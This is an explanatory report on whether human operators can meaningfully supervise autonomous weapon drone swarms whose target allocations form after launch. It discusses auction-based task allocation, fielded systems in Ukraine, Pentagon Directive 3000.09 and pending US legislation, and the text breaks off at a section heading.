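# Can human operators supervise weapon swarms whose plans they learn only after the attack?

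## How a weapon swarm forms its plans, and when a human sees them

A weapon swarm is a group of armed uncrewed vehicles, usually drones, that coordinate with one another and divide tasks without a human directing each one. A commander decides to use the swarm and sets its limits, and an operator watches and directs it during the mission. The drones' software decides in flight which drone attacks which target, and it revises those assignments whenever something changes, so the operator may learn what the swarm planned only after it has acted. Military rules may still treat the swarm as supervised because the operator is able to stop it.

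People disagree about whether operators can be said to supervise a swarm when they learn its plans only after the attack. Some think it is enough that operators can step in. Others think commanders exercise control before launch, when they choose the area, time and targets. Still others want states to ban weapons whose behavior nobody can foresee. Much of the answer depends on how the drones form a plan and when a person could have read it.

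### Many drones at once

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's security service struck Russian bomber bases with small drones it had smuggled into the country in wooden cabins on trucks. The operation is a poor example of a swarm, though people often cite it as one, because each drone seems to have had its own pilot. In *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025), his address that evening, Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine used 117 drones, "with a corresponding number of drone operators involved". *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an essay from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, gives roughly 100 drones, reportedly with one pilot each. The pilots sat outside Russia and controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks, according to *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Washington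 think tank CSIS. An open-source autopilot kept each drone steady when the signal lagged, and image recognition may have helped the pilots hit weak points such as missile pylons.

People worked out all the coordination in a plan that took a year and a half to prepare. If a drone crashed before reaching the bomber it was meant to hit, no software reassigned that bomber to a neighboring drone.

Janes, the defence publisher, quotes the security service as saying that some drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a preplanned route, with the warhead going off automatically at a designated target. Those drones completed the attack without a pilot, but they were not a swarm because they exchanged no information with each other. Autonomy and swarming are separate properties. A single missile can be autonomous, and a tightly coordinated group can wait for a human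 to approve every shot.

*Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi, distinguishes a swarm from a salvo by what the drones do after launch. A hundred drones flying programmed routes are a salvo. They come close to being a swarm once they exchange information, reassign targets after losses and change course as a group. By that test, Russia's mass raids with Shahed attack drones are salvos, since no public evidence shows the drones revising their plans together in flight. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, suggests the term "proto-swarms" for such attacks. Drone light shows also fail the test because, as Enloe points out in *Designing for Doctrine*, one central system sends every aircraft its position.

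Scharre's *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) lists four ways to coordinate a swarm, from most to least centralised: a central planner tasks every drone; squad-level controllers task the drones below them; the drones converge on an answer by voting or auction; or each drone only reacts to its neighbours. Verbruggen notes that many roboticists would not call a group with a central planner a swarm, though such groups are included in policy debates. Someone could display a central planner's plan on a screen, but drones that only react to their neighbours have no plan to display.

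Flocks are also the standard illustration of emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that arises from interactions among members and is not written into any member's instructions. Enloe, a US Air Force engineer, uses the example of Craig Reynolds's "boids", simulated birds that follow three steering rules: avoid collisions, match velocity, and stay near the others. When enough birds follow these rules, a flock forms, turns and re-forms, although no line of the program describes a flock. Enloe considers it a strength that no member has a full picture of the rest, because the group then survives the loss of any of them. But it also means that an operator cannot get a full picture of the swarm from any one drone.

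### In, on and out of the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. This definition is close to the one in the US directive on autonomy in weapons. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop lets the weapon act by itself but can intervene to stop an attack, an arrangement called supervised autonomy. A human out of the loop can neither approve nor stop an attack once the weapon is on its way.

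All of these terms describe a person's power over the swarm, regardless of what the person knows. By definition, somebody with a working stop button is on the loop even if they have no idea what the swarm is doing.

Meaningful human control, the standard meant to close that gap, requires that people have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack for the decision to be theirs. It is disputed nearly everywhere it appears. Verbruggen found scholars using the phrase for the person's place in the loop, for the stages of targeting at which a person can interfere, for a legal device that keeps someone responsible, and for a principle of moral design. Russia objected that the term was politicising, and the United States that it was divisive. According to the Lieber Institute essay, Richard Moyes, who leads the disarmament group Article 36, holds that human decision-making stops being meaningful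 if people do not know how the system reached its decision, where its information came from, or how fresh that information was. A fair amount of conventional targeting would also fail this test if it were applied strictly, since officers fire on intelligence of uncertain age. But these are the right things to look for in a swarm, and the way a swarm plans makes them hard to find.

### Bidding for targets

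Task allocation is the process of deciding which members of a swarm do which tasks. Auctions are among the most common methods, and much of the later work builds on *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, in which Choi, Brunet and How (2009) showed how vehicles could run an auction without an auctioneer. Each vehicle computes its own bids, and neighbours compare bids until they agree on who won.

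A human commander first gives the swarm a goal and sets the mission limits, which are the area, duration, target types and stopping conditions fixed before launch. The drones then share readings, such as their own positions and what their cameras have detected. Each drone's software calculates a figure for how hard it would be for that drone to take each target, and sends it out as a bid.

The cost can be very simple. Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues (2026), in *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions*, simulated drones looking for a missing person, and their bid depends on distance alone:

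bid = 2 × (1 + distance / 10)

Drones in a swarm can divide up tasks by bidding for them, with each task going to the lowest bidder. If only distance counts, a drone 5 metres from a search sector bids 3 for it, and a drone 20 metres away bids 6. Military software considers more than distance. In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, mention location, payload and the drone's chances of survival. *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018) describes a sequential version, in which one task is assigned in each round and the drones update their bids before the next.

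Here is a case small enough to do by hand, with invented costs.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Drone B | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Drone C | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The lowest bid in the table is A's 2 for target 1, so A gets that target. With A and target 1 removed, the lowest remaining bid is C's 4 for target 3, so C gets that one. B is left with target 2, for which it bid 8. The three bids total 14.

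Fourteen is not the best total available. Sending A to target 2, B to target 1 and C to target 3 would give 4 + 3 + 4 = 11. A careful officer working by hand might well find that plan and expect the swarm to follow it. The auction misses it because it accepts the lowest single bid first and keeps that assignment. Designers knowingly accept this because a fleet in a hurry needs a decent allocation now more than a perfect one later, and Choi and colleagues prove a limit on how bad their algorithms' results can get. So even a person who has every number can predict the wrong plan unless they also apply the auction's rule.

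Suppose enemy fire brings down A before it reaches target 1. B and C then bid again. The lowest bid is B's 3 for target 1, so B turns from target 2 to target 1 without anyone ordering it to, while C keeps target 3. If each drone can attack only once, the enemy has spared target 2 by shooting down the drone headed for target 1.

The result is worse if A keeps flying and only its radio fails. B's software receives nothing from A, treats it as lost, and sends B to target 1, even though A is still on its way there. Two warheads arrive at one target and none at the other, although the software on both A and B has worked as designed. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, describe the same failure in simulated relief drones, where groups out of contact with each other each put the same job on their lists or all leave out an urgent one.

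New sightings set off the same process as losses. In one simulation from *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (2025), four drones are working through 18 targets when three more appear, and the software assigns these to drones 2 and 3. In the fortieth second, the simulation destroys drone 1 on its way to target 7. Drone 4 takes over that target and another one. Two more targets then appear, and both go to drone 3. An operator who had memorised the initial allocation would have had outdated information well within the first minute.

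### A plan that exists nowhere

If ten drones each choose one of five targets, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 possible allocations, too many for a commander to read through before approving a plan. The auction arrives at one allocation without going through them all. The count includes many allocations that make no sense and that the bidding rule would never produce, such as sending all ten drones to one truck. It leaves out the order and timing of the attack and any target that nobody had seen at launch.

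With older methods, a commander could in principle see the swarm's final plan before the drones carry it out. The drones negotiate until they all agree and only then move, which Liu and Zhang call "allocate-then-execute". The complete allocation therefore exists for a moment before the drones act, and a working link could send it to the commander's screen.

That stops being possible when the drones cannot all communicate with each other. Liu and Zhang simulate drones with a radio range of 250 metres spread over a much larger area. The swarm breaks up into what they call information islands, which merge and split as the drones move. Each drone keeps its own, partly outdated record of which drone is doing what, and negotiates with whichever neighbours come into range while it carries out its current task. The swarm still completes about 80 per cent of its tasks. The best overall allocation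 appears in the paper's mathematics, but only for an imaginary controller who can see every drone and task at once.

In such a swarm, there may be no full plan before execution. Each drone holds a fragment, and the fragments can contradict one another. People can work out the complete allocation only afterwards, by collecting what each drone did. A better screen would not let operators see the full plan sooner, because there would be no full plan to display.

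Liu and Zhang's design locks a drone onto its task once it has begun serving it or is on its final approach, so that no new bargain can reassign it. The lock keeps drones that carry medicine from switching back and forth between tasks. A weapon with the same lock could not act on new information from its neighbours in the last stretch before impact, unless its designers made an exception.

### Before, during and after

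Before launch, a commander can know the goal, the mission limits, the number and type of drones, and how they performed in tests. The commander can also know how the software computes bids and the composition rule that turns individual drones' readings or votes into one group action. But a commander can know this whole procedure without knowing what plan it will produce. Scharre, who is broadly in favour of swarms, conceded in 2015 that the specific actions of an entirely decentralised swarm "would not necessarily be predictable in advance".

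During the mission the operator may have positions, video, and perhaps the current allocation, but Verbruggen's survey of the research found that operators struggle to form an accurate picture of a swarm's state. They tend to judge by its visible shape, which does not reliably show how well it is doing, and they cannot easily see an agreement forming among the drones. Live updates from every drone take a great deal of bandwidth, and passing them through a lead drone adds delay. Most of this evidence dates from 2019 and came from simulations and laboratories. Interfaces may have improved since then, but the bandwidth problem is less likely to have changed.

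After the mission, people use stored data, called the after-action record, to reconstruct what the swarm did and why. When a drone explodes on its target, it destroys its own copy of that data, so only what it had already transmitted survives.

Knowledge arrives late for three reasons, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different cures.

One obstacle is speed, because an attack can be over before the operator has time to take in the information they receive. In a simulated search by Giacomossi and colleagues, drones took 13 seconds on average to hand over a failed drone's sectors, and nearly 18 when two drones failed, though both times varied very widely. A person could follow changes at that pace, but the whole search area was about 12 metres across and a central program handled the arbitration. Giacomossi and colleagues expect real radios to add delays and inconsistencies.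 The end of an attack leaves less time. In a Maryland demonstration reported by Bloomberg and summarised in InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), an operator marked five points on the image of a tank and pressed one button, and five drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves. At an assumed 20 metres a second, the operator would have ten seconds to notice a mistake and act on it.

The second is lost contact, when jamming, hills or distance cut the link and nothing reaches the operator. Slowing the swarm down would not help here. The drones may well still be in touch with each other, in which case they continue bidding normally while the operator's map stops updating.

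The third is opaque reasoning, where the operator promptly sees what the swarm is doing but cannot tell why. A bid may depend on an image classifier, a trained program that labels what a camera shows, and its engineers often cannot say what in the picture produced the label. Emergence adds a different kind of opacity. Verbruggen writes that engineers can check that every drone meets its specification and still not have validated the behaviour of the group. Opacity is only part of the difficulty, however. In the three-drone example, a few lines of arithmetic completely explain B's change of target, but an operator could still hear of it too late because the swarm acted too fast or the radio was dead.

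### How far fielded swarms coordinate in 2026

Reports from Ukraine seem to contradict each other, mostly because they refer to drone groups of different sizes. The newsletter item *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls self-coordinating swarms a battlefield staple. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, finds that nobody has used swarms there on any meaningful scale, and instead describes current technology as one operator with many platforms. Militarnyi also reports that neither side has used swarms at scale.

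The groups are small. The Economist's *Stronger together* (2026) describes a combat team of one scout and two bombers that runs on software from the company Swarmer. A single operator finds the target with the scout, and the bombers then engage it automatically. The company says it has tested groups of up to 25. According to Militarnyi, Swarmer's system assigns scouting and strike roles and reacts to losses without a separate human command for every decision. The newsletter item reports that the drones coordinate among themselves which attacks first and when.

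Fink and Westlake write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but this is the number of missions that used the software, not the number of swarms. They say the software proposes the best-placed drone, and a human confirms the target and makes the final decision. Defense One (2025) reported that the same software had cut the people needed for a mission from nine to three, which is still some way from one person overseeing dozens of drones.

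Auterion, an American company, is at a similar stage. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* gives the company's account of a January 2026 test in which one operator sent three armed drones against three targets. The firm has shown at least 20 drones working together, and its chief executive told Rozouvan, in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, that the design would work with hundreds. If one drone goes down, another automatically takes over its target. B makes the same switch in the worked example, but here a human has picked the targets beforehand. The Economist thinks this automatic takeover may already be in use in Ukraine.

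Russia's V2U attack drone works more crudely. Each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which sets its place in the queue for targets. If the first drone misses, the second detects the miss and takes over its task. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue and take its followers with it, according to *Stronger together*. This minor fault is a rare public example of how a simple local rule in a fielded weapon can produce a group action that nobody intended.

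Drones on much of the front have less autonomy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) says that a typical strike still involves a pilot for each drone, someone monitoring the sensor feeds, a payload engineer and a commander who makes the decision, and that no one has fielded full autonomy from take-off to strike. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* describes the Bakhmut attack, in which autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers, as a test. *Multi-drone control* (November 2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, presents group control as a new technology for hauling cargo, in which the operator marks an area, software routes the drones without GPS, and the operator flies each one by hand in the final minutes.

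Drones at the front routinely lose contact with their operators, and in tests and some combat use, drones already fly the final seconds of an attack without human control. Groups of a few drones can pass a target from one to another automatically, nearly always after a person has chosen or confirmed it. Swarms of dozens of armed drones that find their own targets and divide them up while cut off from their operator are still a forecast. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist that mature swarms of tens of drones were two or three years off, mainly because the radio networks that let drones share data are hard to scale up. Both sides continue to work towards such swarms. In September 2026, Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* reported that the AI company Anthropic had identified Russian developers using its model to write software for an autonomous strike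 swarm.

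## The view that a person able to step in is supervision enough

People who think a stop button is enough see the swarm operator as much like an officer who sends a platoon to clear a wood. The officer does not approve each shot, and often hears only afterwards who fired at what. On this view, the operator does not need to follow every drone, only to give the group a task, deal with whatever the software flags as unusual, and call off the attack if it goes wrong.

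### The case for it

The number of choices a swarm makes supports this view. If each of 50 drones chooses where to fly or what to attack every 30 seconds, an operator who had to approve every choice would get 100 requests a minute and would soon be pressing "yes" without reading them. If the software settles the routine choices and shows the operator only the unusual cases, such as a vehicle that partly matches the target description, the operator has some time to think about them. In trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person has directed more than a hundred vehicles at once.

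Not knowing the plan may also matter less than it seems. In the three-drone example, B turned to target 1 after enemy fire brought down A. If the operator had picked all three targets and did not mind which drone hit which, learning of the switch a minute late would do no harm. The operator needs to know the plan only if the swarm could form one they would want to stop. This is probably the best argument for the view, but it works only if someone ruled out the unacceptable plans before launch.

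Navies have also relied on supervised weapons for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US warships have carried since about 1980, can find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. Aegis, a combat system that went to sea in 1983, has an automatic mode that launches interceptors under rules the crew sets in advance. In both cases sailors watch and can stop the firing. They have little time to do more, because a missile that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away at 300 metres a second arrives in about 83 seconds.

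Supervised defences have made mistakes. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Decades of Phalanx use are still good evidence that a crew can supervise a gun defending its own ship, but even a spotless record would be weak evidence about a swarm hunting for missile launchers behind enemy lines. A Phalanx gun sits on the same ship as its supervisors, a cable connects them to it, and very little else over open sea looks like a missile heading for the ship. A swarm flies away from its operator, relies on radio, and searches for targets among things that resemble them.

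### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense draws the line in about the same place in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the current text dates from January 2023.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon system selects its own targets. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning they are "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has failed.

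That definition is stricter than requiring only a human on the loop, because a button that works too late would not qualify. But it covers the 
system's design and does not address what the operator knows. The directive also sets no limit on how many drones one person may supervise.

These categories fit swarms awkwardly. The system in Auterion's January test is probably semi-autonomous, because a person picked the targets, even if software decides which drone takes which. If a commander instead orders a swarm to destroy every tank of a certain model in a valley, the swarm is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific target group under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case in between, in which a brigade launches a swarm at a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted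 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then look for the tanks one by one. If the swarm does so, the software is deciding which tanks belong to the group that a person selected.

Whatever the category, the design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the United States said in 2016 that it had left the standard vague on purpose, because the right level of judgment varies with a weapon's operating environment. That makes some sense, since a gun at sea and a swarm over a town need different rules. But because the standard is vague, an operator who does not know what the swarm is currently planning does not clearly violate it.

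The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for it in 2023, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. It also does not require a human in the loop, although officials sometimes talk as if it did. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is wrong if it means the operator approves each attack, because the directive defines weapons that attack without such approval and sets out how officials may authorise them.

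In practice, operators can have more control than the rules require. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator still made the final decision on each target.

### Who has to approve an attack swarm

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before troops get them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the joint chiefs take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. At the first review they check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second they check that training, displays and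 tests have shown that the weapon can be used as intended. A substantial change to the algorithms or the types of target can require a new review. The deputy secretary may waive the review for urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the general rules on human judgment and testing.

Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they select equipment and not people as targets. This exemption fits Phalanx and Aegis well. Operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones by attacking equipment are exempt too, as are certain non-lethal weapons.

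An attack swarm that chooses its own targets fits none of these, no matter how reliably an operator can stop it. The directive therefore only partly supports the view that being able to step in is enough. It accepts something close to that view for defence, but for attack it also requires two rounds of approval by senior Pentagon officials.

The exemption for protecting drones could be a loophole. It clearly covers an escort that shoots down interceptors heading for the swarm. But unlike the exemption for bases and ships, it does not mention local defence, so somebody could argue that it also allows an escort to attack a radar that might later guide a missile towards the swarm.

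Outsiders cannot see how officials resolve such questions. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. Before the memorandum, the Pentagon had to reissue, update or cancel its directives only every ten years.

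Nothing public shows that the Pentagon has issued the update. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still had the January 2023 version in mid-August, and no announcement or news report of a new one seems to have followed. The Pentagon may have finished an update without publishing it, but for now people outside the government can only go by the 2023 text.

The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. Its main aim is to speed up the military's adoption of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action as needed. Because it includes monitoring, this seems to require more than a stop button, but it sets no deadline. An officer could study the results of an attack the next morning, have engineers adjust the software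 before the next attack, and claim to have monitored the outcome and corrected it. The directive's definition of a supervised weapon is better on this point because it requires that operators be able to stop the weapon before the damage becomes unacceptable.

CSIS wants the revision to treat the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself. That would suit swarms, because the drones share software that does much of the deciding. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the Pentagon would change its policy before thinking through the consequences. Horowitz was less worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the human role into law.

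Meanwhile, plans to use such weapons are moving ahead. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operating capability by October 2027, according to a memo that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported on in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### The Senate's version

In June 2026 the Senate's armed services committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of them to a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft would turn the directive's review process into law and require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

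It also describes supervision in more detail than the directive does. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or end its operation, and a fail-safe must let them take manual control. The weapon must give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

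The requirement for monitoring data is the most useful of these for swarms, because it concerns what the operator knows. But its value depends largely on how the Pentagon reads "adequate". One official might accept a map of drone positions, while another might insist on the current list of targets. Making somebody ultimately responsible helps the operator less during an attack, since it provides no extra information. NOTUS points out that the bill also doesn't describe what human judgment would look like. The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee was hardly trying to stop these weapons.

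Congress has not yet settled the bill. The committee reported its version on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, but the announcement does not mention autonomous weapons, and it is unclear whether the June provisions survived. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day. The House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones, a defensive use of the kind the directive already treats leniently.

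### Knowing when to stop

A stop button is useful only if the operator knows something needs to be stopped. In the earlier case, A's radio fails and both A and B attack target 1. The operator may see nothing alarming, because A's icon has frozen or vanished and B's software is working as designed.

Suppose target 1 is a truck parked beside an apartment block, and the operator had accepted the risk of one warhead there but would never have accepted two. The operator had good reason to stop the attack but no way of knowing it. This also weakens the argument that ignorance of the plan is harmless if a person has chosen all the targets, because a person who approves three targets has not necessarily approved every way of distributing three warheads among them.

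A general weakness of supervising by exception is that the software flags only what its engineers thought of as an exception, and it relies on the drones' own information. If an image classifier confidently labels a tractor as a rocket launcher, the operator gets no warning.

Defenders of the directive can fairly reply that its rules require much more than a button. The display must be easy for trained people to understand and must give "transparent feedback on system status", so that operators can make informed decisions about targets. The armed services must certify that operators have had the right training, and must keep that training up to date so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do when an enemy interferes with it. Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions and analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is close to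 what worries people about swarms. Before troops get the weapon, its makers must show that they can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.

These rules would make a real difference if the Pentagon followed them well. An operator who has watched a swarm lose drones in a hundred exercises will have a fair idea what happens when A disappears from the map, and may suspect the double strike before it comes. People who assume the supervisor knows little about the swarm underrate this experience.

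Still, operators have to decide about one particular attack, and training teaches them only how a swarm tends to behave. A display could report every drone's position, battery and mode, and arguably satisfy the rule on status, without showing which target each drone is attacking. Testers can't cover every case either, because even a small swarm can assign drones to targets in far too many ways to try more than a sample, and changes in weather or jamming add more cases.

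The Pentagon also may not always follow its own rules closely. In October 2026 Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, published a report on the military's AI projects. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, writes that officials said these projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. The Senate's draft would give much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget would be cut by two-thirds under this year's request, according to the Arms Control Association.

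### With the link down for hours

A display can't help an operator once it stops receiving data. The 2023 directive has no separate rule for a lost link. The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required that if communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles not select any target an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 text has a similar effect through its definitions. A weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when communications fail counts as autonomous, so it normally needs the senior review, though the reviewers may approve it.

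The label "operator-supervised" is harder to defend in these conditions. Operators of such a weapon must be able to end an engagement even when the weapon has failed, and the directive's glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. On a literal reading, a swarm that keeps fighting for hours beyond its operator's reach does not meet the definition. Arguably, the definition is about design, so a rare fault such as a broken cable would not change how a Phalanx gun is classified. But drones at the front in Ukraine routinely lose contact, and designers who know this can hardly assume a working link when they call a swarm supervised.

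The directive's other requirements hold up unevenly.

| Requirement | Link working | Link down for hours |
|---|---|---|
| Operator can end an engagement | Yes, if the order arrives in time | No |
| Feedback on status | As fresh as the bandwidth allows | Stops at the last update before the break |
| Training | Helps people interpret what they see | Helps people guess what they cannot see |
| Realistic testing | Shows how the swarm usually behaves | Useful if testers also cut the link for hours |
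| Senior review | Takes place before troops get the weapon | Useful if the officials considered long outages |
| Limits on time and area | Swarm stops or asks for new input | Swarm can only stop |

Of the requirements here, only the limits on time and area constrain the swarm without a person's help. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other conditions that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Drones can carry a clock and a map, so they can follow this rule without a radio, although jamming of satellite navigation may make it hard for them to locate the boundary.

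How much protection the rule gives depends on the time and area limits the commander sets. Suppose a commander allows six hours over 400 square kilometres, and jamming cuts the link after ten minutes. For the next 5 hours and 50 minutes, the swarm could keep choosing targets anywhere in that area without exceeding its limits. If a column of refugees enters the area in the third hour, nobody can call the swarm back.

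Engineers could deal with this by making each drone's permission to attack expire unless the operator renews it by signal. If permission lasted ten minutes, the swarm in this example would stop attacking no later than 20 minutes into the mission. Operators would never lose control for long, but the enemy could disarm the whole swarm by jamming that signal. Militaries want autonomous drones largely because they keep working under jamming.

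The directive does not require such a feature. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. A commander could therefore send out a swarm that keeps fighting without a signal and still comply, if the weapon had passed its reviews and the limits were sensible. But nobody would supervise that swarm while it was cut off, and any human control over its attacks would have to come from decisions people made before launch.

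## The view that human control is exercised before launch

Commanders have long sent out forces they could not watch. A submarine may go weeks without transmitting, and the admiral who ordered the patrol still commands it. Some people think of a swarm in the same way. They judge human control by whether the commander gave a clear order, set sensible limits and knew what kind of force would carry it out, so in their view losing radio contact after launch does not remove that control.

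Scharre uses the example of D-Day, when the airdrop over Normandy scattered the Allied paratroopers and wrecked their detailed plans. The Germans still found the small groups behind their lines almost impossible to counter. Scharre thinks soldiers in that position can manage on guidance as simple as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you". Air forces also send people to look for targets that nobody has located yet. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a standard type of mission in which a fighter crew searches a set area, or "box", and passes what it finds to a strike aircraft.

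Armies call the general practice "mission command". The commander states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, trace it to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago, and NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy.

### The argument from speed

Supporters add that a side which waits for human approval will lose to one that does not. Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash*, an older report on a US Army panel, includes one panelist's account of simulations in which a company of 200 to 300 soldiers used swarms of highly autonomous robots and constantly wanted to interrupt them. Sending someone a picture of the target and waiting for them to press the button takes "an eternity at machine speed". The panelist believed that an army that held its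 AI back to the pace of its soldiers would be beaten.

For drones that attack ground targets, the delay caused by human approval is easy to overstate. A drone that flies 15 kilometres at 20 metres a second is in the air for twelve and a half minutes, so a 20-second approval adds less than 3 per cent to that time. The delay hardly matters if the target is a parked truck, though it could be fatal in a fight between drones. The panelist also argued that a robot that needs permission can do nothing when it cannot reach the person who gives it. This is the better argument, because jamming can prevent the approval from ever arriving.

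A more careful version appears in The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece from 2026. Its figures come from cyber security, where, according to one industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell below a day in 2026. The piece is much more hesitant about lethal weapons. It argues that a reviewer who has no time to check anything adds delay but no safety. Militaries should therefore either slow or narrow the system until the reviewer can check its decisions, or admit that the machine decides and hold responsible the people who built it, tested it and chose what it was allowed to do. But it concedes that for most of these systems nobody has yet gathered the evidence that would justify trusting them.

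The Army panel also praised AI for finding tactics in simulation that no human had thought of, which micromanagement would suppress. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of control before launch. The commander who signed the order would not have thought of such a tactic either, and can claim control only if the limits would keep even an unforeseen tactic acceptable.

### From flight plans to boxes

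How much a commander decides in advance depends on the kind of order. The commander can write a detailed plan and let the swarm adapt it, or set only a task such as "find enemy targets". Scharre also describes a looser method, in which the commander changes the swarm's goals or preferences, for instance by marking targets as attractive and threats as repellent on a virtual map.

It also depends on how the drones coordinate. Scharre's four models leave different amounts to the machines.

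| Model | Communication needed | What software decides after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Central planner | High bandwidth to one point | Every drone's task, in a single plan |
| Squad-level controllers | High bandwidth, through a chain of controllers | Each squad's task, then each drone's |
| Vote or auction | Low bandwidth between drones | Who does what, by agreement among the drones |
| Reaction to neighbours | No direct messages | Each drone's next move, with no shared plan |

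Scharre thinks the best swarm would switch between control models, using bandwidth when it is available and deciding locally when it is not. A commander who approved a centrally planned swarm may then be responsible for one that decides locally, minutes after jamming begins. The order would have to be safe under every model the swarm could fall back on.

Planners have already had to adjust to giving looser orders. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that when the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 tiny drones released from an aircraft, someone asked for a flight plan for each drone. The drones chose their own paths in flight, so planners had to move from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box". In 2020 a swarm could follow an order to go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around them, but only after engineers had defined "red thing" and "protective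 boundary" in code. It could not follow an order like "take that hill". Software now handles ordinary language far better, but someone still has to decide what the words in an order cover.

Looser orders let one person direct many more drones. Scharre told Roght (2017), in *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, that someone who tasks vehicles one by one can handle fewer than ten, much as a fire team leader can manage three soldiers but not twenty. Someone who tasks the swarm as a single unit faces basically no limit on its size. This applies to the effort of giving the order, but the harm a bad order can do still grows with every drone that receives it.

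### Command in place of control

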